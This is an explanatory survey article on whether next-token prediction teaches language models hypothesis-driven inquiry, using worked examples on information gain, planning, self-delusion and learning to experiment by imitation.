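# Next-Token Prediction and Hypothesis-Driven Inquiry in Language Models

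## Predicting text and conducting an inquiry

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train it mainly by next-token prediction. They run it over enormous amounts of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Detectives, doctors and scientists use hypothesis-driven inquiry when the facts they have do not settle a question. They consider several rival explanations, look for an observation that would distinguish between them, revise their views based on the result, and at some point stop and decide. Researchers disagree about whether training a model on next-token prediction makes it skilled at hypothesis-driven inquiry.

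### Next-token prediction

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the ...". A good model puts most of its probability on "sun" and very little on unrelated words. For that it needs some grammar (a noun is due), some grasp of meaning (the noun names a thing that other things can circle) and a fact of astronomy. The training loss turns the quality of the prediction into a number:

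loss = −log₂ p(true next token | text so far)

The vertical bar means "given". The loss is 0.15 bits if the model gave "sun" a probability of 0.9, 1 bit if it gave 0.5, and 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01. Developers mostly use the natural logarithm, which changes only the unit. Training averages the loss over all the tokens in the text and changes the model's internal numbers in the direction that lowers the average.

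Overconfidence raises a model's average loss. Suppose that in the training text "The coin came up" continues with "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives "heads" 0.9 and "tails" 0.1 has a slightly lower loss when the text says "heads" but a much higher one when it says "tails", so its average is 1.74 bits. The extra 0.74 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) state in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that, in general, the average loss equals the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, plus the divergence between the text's probabilities and the model's. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities toward those of the text, and favors true statements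 only to the extent that the text contains them. If most documents of some kind repeat a mistake, the model with the lowest loss will usually repeat it when it continues a document of that kind.

To write text, the software draws a token from these same probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats. Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that a perfect next-token predictor is also a perfect generator of documents, because the probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. For imperfect predictors, they proved a weaker result. If a recurrent neural network (an older design than today's usual one) of suitable size has the lowest loss its size allows, then no test of limited complexity that looks at a fixed number of tokens can reliably tell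 its output from the training text. The theorem assumes the loss has been minimised, which real training only approximates.

Cao and Vempala also use the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" to show where a model of limited size has to fail. The writer of such a sentence could have picked two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. The model has to start from the product and factor it, and most experts believe that no ordinary computer can do this in a reasonable time for large enough numbers.

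Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known example of how much a low loss can require. It appears in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, the transcript of his 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. On the last page of a long detective novel, the detective has gathered all the clues and is about to name the culprit. The next token is that name, and a model has to have followed the plot to predict it well.

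There is more direct evidence that predictors can track things the text never states. Suppose a machine moves at random between three hidden states and prints a letter at each move. The best possible predictor of its letters has to keep a probability for each hidden state and revise it after every letter. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 machines of this general kind, 30 of them newly designed. A linear formula applied to the models' internal activity closely recovered the correct probabilities, explaining between 83% and 99% of their variation at the best layer. When the researchers overwrote that activity with the pattern for an unrelated set of probabilities, the predictions became much worse, so the models were using that activity to predict. However, the researchers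 chose machines that the models already predicted well, and the models had no control over which letters they saw next.

### The stages of training

"Trained to predict the next token" describes one stage in making a current model. A pretrained model has been through only that stage, and all later training is called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides post-training into two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on further examples they have chosen, usually with the same next-token loss. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

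*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the process in unusual detail. The team first trained its largest model to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, much of it synthetic. A middle stage applied the same loss to about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. In post-training, the team used reinforcement learning to make five specialist versions of the model, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning. Each acted in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, while a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the specialists into one model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning.

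Most of the computing still went into prediction, but the model's own actions determined its next input and its score only under reinforcement learning. This distinction is slightly less clear in the middle stage, because its data include records of agents (models that take actions through software tools) at work. Training on those records is imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by predicting the recorded actions of others, without acting during training.

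Leading commercial developers publish less detail, but their stages follow the same order. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), an account of the same 2023 conversation, reports that Sutskever described post-training as the stage in which developers convey to the network what they want from it, including guardrails. Many developers now also use this stage to make reasoning models, which learn, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Next-token prediction is therefore only one possible reason such a model conducts an inquiry well or badly.

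### Inquiry as a loop

Statisticians describe inquiry as a loop of four steps: hold a belief, choose a query, update the belief based on the answer, and either repeat the loop or stop and decide. A query is any action taken to learn something, such as asking a question, running a blood test or making a trial move in a game.

Suppose that someone has stolen a painting from a country house and that eight guests are equally under suspicion. A belief is a probability for each hypothesis, here 1/8 for each guest. Its uncertainty is its entropy:

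H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses h. For eight equal suspects this comes to 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no answers it takes to single out one thing among eight by repeated halving.

Now a witness who saw the thief, and who always tells the truth, answers a question. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis h after the answer a:

p(h | a) = p(a | h) × p(h) / p(a)

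The new probability is the old probability multiplied by how likely the answer would be if the hypothesis were true, divided by how likely the answer was overall. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose four of the guests slept upstairs, and the detective asks whether the thief did. The answer "yes" is certain if the thief is one of those four, impossible otherwise, and has a probability of 1/2 overall. If the answer is "yes", the probability for each upstairs guest rises from 1/8 to (1 × 1/8) / (1/2) = 1/4, and the probability for everyone else falls to zero.

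The detective has to choose a question before hearing the answer. The standard method is to work out the update for every possible answer and average the results. The expected information gain of a query q is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

EIG(q) = H(now) − Σ p(a) × H(after answer a)

Here are two questions the detective might ask.

| Question | Answer | Chance of it | Belief afterwards | Uncertainty left |
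|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the thief sleep upstairs? | Yes | 1/2 | 1/4 for each of the four upstairs | 2 bits |
| | No | 1/2 | 1/4 for each of the four downstairs | 2 bits |
| Was it the pianist? | Yes | 1/8 | 1 for the pianist | 0 bits |
| | No | 7/8 | 1/7 for each of the other seven | 2.81 bits |

The first question always leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so its expected gain is 1 bit. The second leaves 2.46 bits on average and gains about 0.54. It has a one in eight chance of ending the case at once, but otherwise it removes only one name. A detective who keeps halving the list needs exactly three questions, while one who asks about the guests by name needs 4.4 on average.

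The formula also allows for witnesses who make mistakes. If this one is right 80% of the time, a "yes" to the first question raises the probability for each upstairs guest to 0.20 and lowers it for each of the others to 0.05, and the expected gain falls from 1 bit to 0.28. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), which builds a question-asking method for language models on this formula, gives an extreme case from a game of guessing a famous person. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is unpredictable, but it would be almost as unpredictable if one already knew who the person was, so asking gains only 0.01 bits in the paper's illustration, compared with 0.80 for "European?".

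All these formulas use the inquirer's own probabilities. If the real thief was a ninth person the detective never considered, three truthful answers can still remove all 3 bits of uncertainty and leave an innocent guest as the only suspect. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues studied a similar gap between certainty and correctness in sixteen open models working through reasoning problems. As pretrained models grew more certain about the answer, the probability of the right answer did not reliably rise. Post-training generally strengthened the connection between the two.

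### Looking ahead, and knowing when to stop

Taking the query with the highest expected information gain at every turn is a greedy strategy. It chooses each query, as *PASOA* (2024) puts it, "as if it was the last one", and can gain less information overall than planning ahead. Suppose the detective has two hours. In one hour, the detective can ask the witness a question, fetch the key to the lodge, or use the key to read a register there that names the thief. Fetching the key yields no information, so a greedy detective asks two questions, gains 2 bits and still has two suspects. A detective who plans ahead fetches the key in the first hour, reads the register in the second and gains all 3 bits.

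*Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) shows the same pattern in a simulation. A vehicle had to locate the source of a drifting contaminant plume with two measurements, and was penalized for moving. Under the greedy policy, it moved left toward the best immediate reading and then had to chase the plume when the wind carried it right. The average reward was 0.07, compared with 0.15 for a policy that usually sent the vehicle to the right immediately.

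Greedy choice is still common. It is simple to compute, and *Optimal experimental design* (2024) adds that it suits cases where nobody knows how many experiments there will be. Planning further ahead takes more computation and did not always do better in *PASOA*'s tests. Greedy choice is therefore a fair standard for judging a single question but a less reliable one for judging a whole inquiry.

Bits can also be the wrong thing to count. The value of information is how much a query is expected to improve the final decision:

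value(q) = expected payoff of the best decision after the answer − expected payoff of the best decision now

Suppose the detective may ask the truthful witness one question and must then name a thief. Without asking, the detective has a 1/8 chance of being right. Asking the upstairs question raises that chance to 1/4. Asking about the pianist also raises it to 1/4, because there is a 1/8 chance that the answer identifies the thief and a 7/8 chance that the detective must guess among the seven remaining suspects. The upstairs question yields nearly twice as many bits as the pianist question, but the two are equally useful for naming the thief.

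Or suppose that the pianist is about to catch a train and the only decision is whether to hold her. Without asking anything, letting her go is right seven times in eight. The question about her makes the decision right every time. The upstairs question provides a full bit of information but has no value for this decision, because even if the answer points to her side of the house, she is probably innocent and it is still best to let her go.

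The same quantity gives a rule for the last step of the loop. Continuing makes sense while some further query, or planned series of queries, is worth more than the resources it uses. Doctors call stopping too early premature closure, which means settling on an answer before seeking the available evidence. Continuing too long wastes queries on answers that could no longer change the decision.

### Being given the facts and having to get them

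Someone who is given the witness's three answers and asked who took the painting has to find the one guest who fits. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this passive reasoning, because the problem statement contains everything needed to solve it. In active reasoning, the solver starts with part of the information and has to decide what to ask for. The reader of Sutskever's novel has a passive problem by the last page, but the detective had an active one because the detective had to choose whom to question.

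Zhou and colleagues built a set of active tests. One is a murder case with five suspects to interrogate. In another, the model has up to 25 guesses to find a secret four-digit number, one of 5,040 possibilities. After each guess it learns how many digits are right and how many of those are in the right place. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that did well on passive tests, found the number in 35% of games. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the figure is of historical interest. The figure also doesn't separate two causes of failure. A model can lose by choosing uninformative guesses or by misreading the feedback on good ones, and Zhou and colleagues saw models misread it. One way to separate the two is to give the same model a record of well-chosen guesses with their feedback and ask for the number. If it now succeeds, it had failed because it chose poor guesses.

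## The argument that prediction does not teach inquiry, and the replies

Critics give three reasons for doubting that next-token prediction teaches inquiry. The first is that the training objective rewards a model for matching text, not for asking useful questions. The second is that most written accounts of an inquiry in the training data begin after someone has gathered the facts. The third is that a predictor can mistake its own choices for evidence about the world once it starts to act. Each reason implies a different remedy.

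### Matching text and asking good questions

In the example of the stolen painting and its eight suspects, detectives in the training text might ask "Was it the pianist?" 80% of the time and "Did the thief sleep upstairs?" 20% of the time. The model with the lowest loss gives the two questions those same probabilities. If the software draws its question from them, it gains 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.63 bits on average, while always asking the upstairs question would gain 1 bit. More transcripts of the same kind would only bring the model closer to asking about the pianist 80% of the time.

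But if every detective in the text asked the upstairs question, the same loss would train the model to produce it too. The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that a predictor's questions are on average about as good as those of the people it predicts, but not the claim that prediction cannot teach inquiry at all.

Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, come closer to that stronger claim. They call AI "largely backward-looking and imitative" and contrast it with people, who reason from theories about causes. A theory can give someone a reason to run an experiment when the existing data do not, and the experiment then produces new data. They call cases in which a belief goes beyond the evidence for it "data-belief asymmetries", and their main example is heavier-than-air flight. A learner whose beliefs stay close to the existing data would have little reason to build the aircraft.

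The emphasis on experiment rests on a distinction that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made famous, between association, which is what one can expect after seeing something, and intervention, which is what one can expect after making it happen. A falling barometer needle is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand gives no reason to expect one. A model in pretraining can only observe, but some of the text it reads was written by people who intervened and reported what happened.

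Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, uses this second point to reach a mixed verdict. Philosophers of science often distinguish inductivism, which derives general rules from particular cases, from the method of proposing a hypothesis about the subject and then testing it. Pietsch classes language models as inductive because their designers build in almost no assumptions about language, but argues that the kind of induction they use is also the logic of experiment. Training compares a huge number of passages that differ in some respects and agree in others, and so finds which differences in the earlier words change the next one. An experimenter compares cases in the same way but also decides which cases to create, whereas a model in pretraining is limited to the variation the text happens to contain.

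Felin and Holweg's argument is strongest for inquiries that need a new hypothesis. It is weaker when the hypotheses are already known, as with the eight guests or a patient who has one of several known diseases. The inquirer then needs probabilities for those hypotheses and a way to compare queries, and neither requires a belief that the data don't yet support.

### Asking a predictor for success

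One reply to the 80% problem is to prompt the model for better-than-average text. If the prompt describes a brilliant detective, or states that the case was solved in three questions, the model should predict what a successful inquirer would write. This often helps, but in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found a flaw that remains even with a perfect predictor.

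They illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best plan. Choosing a heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever the player does afterwards. Every other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns to predict players who choose at random. A first diamond leads to a win only one time in four, because the player must then choose two more diamonds by luck. A first heart leads to a win one time in two. Two thirds of winning games therefore begin with a heart, so a perfect predictor, asked for the first card of a winning game, gives the heart a probability of 2/3. But if it started with a diamond and continued to predict a winning game, it would choose diamonds in both remaining rounds and win every time. The predictor favors the heart, even though the diamond is the better opening, because the players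 in its data usually failed to follow a first diamond with two more.

Many first steps in an inquiry, such as fetching the key to the lodge, help only if the detective follows them up. In the records of careless detectives who fetched the key but never used it, fetching it would look like a poor start.

Retraining the model on its own winning games would change its answer, but training it on more games by random players would not. Under the rule that Douglas and colleagues give, one round of retraining raises the probability of a first diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, and further rounds raise it to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. They proved that repeated retraining leads to the best policy in the limit, and saw the expected improvement in small models trained on simple games. This method requires the model to play games and something to record who won, which pretraining on a fixed body of text does not provide.

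### What a predictor represents

Another reply, from Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, is that the phrase "just a next-token predictor" describes the process that shaped the model but reveals little about the model itself. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person working out a sum is thinking about the sum. Alexander adds that, on a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain itself learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, and no one concludes from this that people cannot think.

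This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the training objective alone that a model has no knowledge or reasoning, but it is weaker against the claim about inquiry. A brain that predicts its next sensation also moves the head and hands, so it partly controls what it will have to predict. Evolution selected animals by the results of their actions. Alexander accepts that differences between the prediction tasks may produce different strengths and weaknesses, and skill at choosing what to observe could be one of them. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what a predictor has learned.

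One group of experiments looks for beliefs inside the network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain why a predictor might need more information than predicting the next token seems to require. For example, a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who joins in the middle and sees "01" knows that a random digit comes next, followed by a 0. Someone who sees "10" does not know whether the 1 or the 0 was the random digit. Both observers should give 0 and 1 equal chances as the next digit, but their different beliefs about the machine lead to different predictions for the digit after that.

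A model that kept only the information needed to predict the next token could treat the two observers' positions as the same. Shai and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer, the usual design for language models, on the output of a machine that prints two random digits and then a third that depends on both. An observer who reasons correctly about this machine passes through 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. For each pair of beliefs, the researchers measured how much the model's internal activity differed. These differences closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched the distances between next-digit probabilities much less well (0.31). This happens because an error on a later token also adjusts the network's computation at earlier tokens, so training favors keeping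 information that will be useful later.

That model was tested on the machine it had trained on, whereas the open models that Balcells and colleagues studied had probably never seen most of their machines and had to work them out from the prompt. Their predictions took roughly 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle. Even then, the typical prediction was only about as accurate as a rule that looks at the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and machine, the researchers could extract better predictions from the inner layers than the model produced, so a model can encode a good belief about the machine and only partly use it.

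Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved the test closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight hidden directions, switching to a neighboring direction after about 20 tokens on average. A small transformer then trained on the text alone. Its internal activity explained 49% of the variation in the correct probabilities for the eight directions, and it identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. A second model, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, could not learn which directions were neighbors but still reached 41%. Most of the result therefore came from recognizing the current direction from recent words, and a smaller part from learning how the direction tended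 to change.

Beliefs are harder to find in large pretrained models where researchers have not planted a variable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a group of internal signals can produce the expected geometric shape merely because each signal covers a different region of a shared variable, even when the signals do not represent a mixture of hypotheses.

Even with that caution, these experiments undermine the idea that predictors learn only which words go together. They show networks performing something close to the belief-updating step of the loop, but they don't test the choice of query.

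### Planning a rhyme

Choosing a query also requires looking ahead, and rhyming verse can show whether models do. A poet who improvises until the last word of the line may find that no rhyme fits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal signals for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the signal for "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line as well as its end, so that the line led to "habit". In a separate test on 25 poems, they inserted a signal for a different word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found signals for a planned word in only about half the poems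 they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had been post-trained, so its planning might not have come from next-token prediction. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) addressed this by testing 23 open models, including versions without post-training. They changed the internal activity at one position near the end of the first line, using whichever position and layer worked best, and this generally changed the rhyme at the end of the second. They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to complete what was left. The models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which means the middle of the line had been leading up to it. Post-trained models rhymed better than their base versions, but both showed evidence of planning.

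Researchers disagree about how far this extends. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word and to prepare for it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internal mechanisms they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom wrote the line to lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also reports that representations suited to planning a rhyme appear mainly in larger models.

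In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for Haiku's planning site in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. In one test, Jacopin replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin reads this as a limit on where the finding applies, not a refutation. The results may conflict with those of Maar and colleagues partly because Jacopin replaced activity only at the line break, while Maar and colleagues could also intervene at the last word of the first line.

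The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that next-token prediction makes all planning impossible. A model that writes "like a starving" so that it can end on "rabbit" is limiting its choice of words now to get a word it needs later, just as the detective fetches the key first. Rhyming is still an easy kind of planning because the model writes the last word itself, while a detective has to plan for several possible answers without controlling which one comes.

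### Whole sequences and false first steps

There is also a mathematical reason to expect some planning. As noted earlier, a perfect next-token predictor is also a perfect generator of documents. The reverse holds too, because the correct probability for the next token depends on how likely each possible ending of the text is. Suppose the carrot couplet can end in only two ways, with the "starving rabbit" line at a probability of 0.6 and "His hunger was a powerful habit" at 0.4. After "His hunger was", the correct probabilities are 0.6 for "like" and 0.4 for "a". To get them right, a model in effect needs to weigh the two complete lines.

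Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, cite a 2025 result by Blondel and colleagues. It establishes an equivalence between next-token prediction and models that score each whole sequence and turn the scores into probabilities. Yan and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next token in effect trains it to plan whole sequences.

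This kind of planning weighs each ending by how likely it is, whereas an inquirer weighs endings by how useful they would be. If most detectives in the text bungle the case, a model that plans whole sequences perfectly will plan a bungled case, so the equivalence does not remove the difficulty with the 80%.

Yan and colleagues also asked why real models plan less well than the theory suggests. Their explanation is that a prompt written by a person differs slightly from text the model would produce. The model's output therefore reflects its general tendencies at first and fits the task better as its own text accumulates. They gave two open models 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and asked for more. When the true average was 10, the first number from Llama-3.1-8B averaged −1.9. When the prompt instead contained 64 numbers that Llama had written in the first round, its first number averaged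 9.4.

The effect was less consistent across all seven averages they tried. Llama's first number became clearly more accurate for three and less accurate for two. For the other model, Qwen-2.5-7B, none of the seven differences was statistically significant.

In their other experiment, the models wrote lists of guesses at people's heights. The researchers tried to predict each number from the model's internal activity eight tokens earlier, and their predictions became more accurate as the list grew. They took this as a sign of stronger planning. Hanna and Ameisen's objection to such evidence applies here. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, one could predict its future tokens even if it planned nothing. Yan and colleagues also had the models pick the most probable token every time, which makes repetitive lists more likely. The experiments plausibly explain why small models take poor first steps,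 but give limited support to the idea that models recover by planning better.

### Text that leaves out the search

A critic can accept everything above and still argue that the training data teaches little about inquiry. People usually write up an inquiry after they have the facts. The report of the stolen painting states that the thief slept upstairs and that a register named the culprit. It leaves out the evening the detective spent investigating the gardener, and it seldom explains why the detective asked one question before another. Predicting such a report gives a model practice in drawing conclusions from facts but very little in deciding which facts to get. Clinical researchers have explained some diagnostic failures this way, because written cases tend to include the test results.

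Felin and Holweg describe a related gap between what a child hears and what a model is trained on. They estimate that a child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years, and that a language model of early 2024 was trained on some 13 trillion tokens. The child hears mostly spontaneous speech, which people use to get things done together, while the model's training text is mostly planned and edited writing. Felin and Holweg offer this as a general difference between human and machine learning, but it also suggests why a great deal of text might contain little inquiry, whereas a child who asks a question gets an answer to it.

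One reply is that some text does record the search. Court transcripts contain lawyers' questions in the order they were asked, and people on programming forums try one fix after another. Developers can also produce such records on purpose. The K2 Team's data, for example, included records of agents using software tools. If the data are the whole problem, adding enough good records should solve it without changing the loss.

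### Taking one's own choice as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, identified a problem that can persist however much data a model is trained on. In their example, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the other box holds a frog. Experts know where the prize is, and they always open that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. The expert opens box A in half the records and box B in the other half, and always finds the prize.

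As a predictor, the model works perfectly. When it sees an expert open box A, Bayes' rule gives:

p(prize in A | expert opened A) = p(expert opens A | prize in A) × p(prize in A) / p(expert opens A) = 1 × 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1

This is correct, because the expert's choice gives away what the expert knew.

Now the model has to act, and nobody tells it where the prize is. It imitates the experts by opening A half the time and B half the time. Suppose it picks A. The text in front of it now looks exactly like a record in which an expert picked A, so it predicts the prize with probability 1. But its pick was a coin toss, equally likely wherever the prize was, and the correct calculation is:

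p(prize in A | model picked A at random) = 1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In Pearl's terms, the model has treated an intervention as an association. The correct calculation excludes the model's choice of box from the evidence about where the prize is, but includes what the model finds when it opens the box.

A few bad results may not correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines, where the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model's data picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model counts its own pick as an expert's, picking a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss should divide those odds by 3, since 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds therefore double each time the model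 plays a machine and loses, so it becomes more confident that the machine is the best one. In one run, such a model played the same bad machine 19 times in 20 rounds while winning only 5 times. Two of its three runs settled mainly on a wrong machine. When the calculation left out the model's own picks as evidence, all three runs ended mostly on the best one.

For a language model, the hidden knowledge is what the people who wrote the text knew. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model treats its own guess as informed and continues as though Maxwell were the author. The same mechanism could cause premature closure in an inquiry. Detectives in novels usually have grounds for their accusations, so a model that has accused the gardener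 at random may continue as if it had grounds.

The size of the error depends on how reliable the experts were. If they opened the right box only 70% of the time, the model's random pick would raise the probability it assigns to that box from 0.5 to 0.7. If the experts also guessed, the pick would not change the probability. Ortega and colleagues also point out that informative observations shrink the error. For example, if the model could already see inside the box, its pick would not change the probability either.

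They propose a change in training to remove it. The model gives its probabilities for the expert's next action, then takes its own action, which goes into the record. An expert who knows where the prize is then reveals the right action, and the loss compares the model's probabilities with it. The model also predicts what is in the box it opened. Because the box holds a frog half the time, the model learns that its own picks carry no information about the prize.

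The method needs a knowledgeable expert to be present throughout. A stored record stops being usable as soon as the model picks a different box from the expert, because nobody knows what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues described learning from stored records as an open problem and stressed that more records would not solve it.

Douglas and colleagues showed that a model doesn't need an expert if it can act and see the results. After retraining on its own attempts, half of which end with a frog, the model gives the prize a probability of 1/2. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own actions, which may be one reason it makes models better agents. But the results have to come from outside the model, because repeating a guess, such as the one about Maxwell, doesn't test it. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text just goes back into its training data, relearning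 from it will confirm the model's delusions.

The two-box problem also shows which records are safe to imitate. A detective who does not know who the thief is would ask whether the thief slept upstairs no matter who was guilty. The question therefore gives no evidence of who the thief is, and a model that imitates it is not misled. The model can be misled when it imitates people who already knew the answer, such as a teacher leading a class to a result or an author who has planned the ending. Such people are common in finished accounts, so the shortage of real searches in the data also makes self-delusion more likely.

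### What each argument predicts

If the strong form of the argument from the objective is correct, no text will teach a model to choose informative queries in unfamiliar problems, no matter how skilled the inquirers who wrote it. If the modest form is correct, a model can become about as good as those inquirers, but it must be scored on its results to surpass them reliably.

If the argument from the data is right, next-token training will work when the text contains enough complete searches, including the dead ends, and reinforcement learning will also help, because a model that acts produces such searches for itself. But reinforcement learning changes both the objective and the data, so an improvement after it can't settle whether the argument from the data or the argument from the objective is right. Imitation learning changes only the data, so if a model trained purely to predict the recorded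 actions of experimenters can investigate a new problem well, the strong form of the argument from the objective is wrong.

If the argument about a model's own actions is right, models should trust their own earlier statements too much. A model should become more confident in a guess after writing it down, even though it has learned nothing new. Training on more text by knowledgeable writers should not fix this, but training on the model's own actions and their real results should. A tester could show a model the same guess twice, once as its own earlier statement and once with a note that a coin toss had produced it, and compare the probabilities the model gives. If the two probabilities match, the model is not making this error.

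## Learning to experiment by imitation alone

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that imitation alone can teach a learner to experiment. It showed that a learner that has only seen past experiments, as a student might in a textbook, can run new ones successfully, provided it can act once its training is over.

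### Experiment first, then pursue the goal

The argument starts from records with two parts. In the first, an expert changes each variable of a system in turn and observes what happens. In the second, the expert receives a goal and uses the findings to reach it. The experiments are easy to imitate because they follow the same routine for every system. A learner that repeats the routine on a new system collects all the evidence it needs about how that system works. It then only has to draw the right conclusion from that evidence, which is a passive problem that can in principle be learned from records.

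The routine also avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, because the expert starts with a variable chosen at random and takes the rest in order, without using any hidden knowledge.

To see whether a real network would do this, Lampinen and colleagues simulated systems of five variables, A to E. Each episode had new causal links with new strengths, plus some random noise. The agent was a transformer trained from scratch, not a language model. It first had five moves to experiment, each of which set one variable to 4 or −4 and showed all the values before and after. It then had to make a named variable as large as possible. Its training only taught it to give a high probability to the expert's recorded moves.

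The researchers trained the agent on records from 1,277 patterns of links, all chosen so that D never affected E, either directly or through other variables. D and E could still rise and fall together, for instance because B affected both. An agent that had memorized the records would have concluded that changing D would not raise E. In the test, D was the main influence on E, and the agent had to discover this from five experiments of its own. It earned close to the highest possible reward.

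A high reward could also come from a shortcut, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with four simple rules. Two used correlation to pick the variable that best predicted the goal variable, one considering each variable alone and the other controlling for the rest. The other two made crude use of the experiments. One repeated the move that had produced the highest value of the goal variable, and the other chose the move that had changed it most, reversing the move's sign if the goal variable had fallen. These rules earn some reward because they often agree with the expert, but the agent matched the expert significantly more often than it matched any of them. Agents that could only watch the system, in both training and testing, did much worse.

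The result depended on how varied the records were. The agent handled the missing link less well when the records covered 428 patterns of links instead of 1,277, and it did poorly with 195.

The five-variable agent changed every variable in every episode, so it never had to decide which experiments were worth doing. In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in any episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert experimented on them alone. When the cue marked a set of five that had never appeared in training, the agent still changed each marked variable once and left the others alone. It had adapted its plan to a new case, but the cue identified which variables to test, so the agent did not have to work out from earlier results which experiment would be most informative.

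### Four worked examples for a pretrained model

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model with no post-training, on a text game with three objects. The player wins by choosing the object that is unique in one feature (color, shape or texture), but isn't told which feature matters. The player first gets three experiments. In each, the three objects start out identical, and the player changes one feature of one object and learns whether choosing that object wins. In the final round, each object is unique in a different feature, and the player has to pick one.

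The prompt contained four worked games in which the winning feature was always one of two, such as color or shape. Chinchilla then played a game in which the winning feature was a third one. When the worked games included explanations of each experiment's result and reasoning before the final choice, the model usually succeeded with the new feature. With neither, it failed on the new feature but had some success with the two in the examples.

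Two details limit this result. For each condition, the researchers chose the best of ten candidate prompts, scoring them on games with the familiar features. The expert in the examples also always tested color, then shape, then texture. Chinchilla did worse when the expert stopped testing once the winning feature was known, as an efficient inquirer would. It did far worse when texture was the new feature, because then no example included a test of texture. Since the model could copy the order of the experiments from the examples, its main achievement was using the results.

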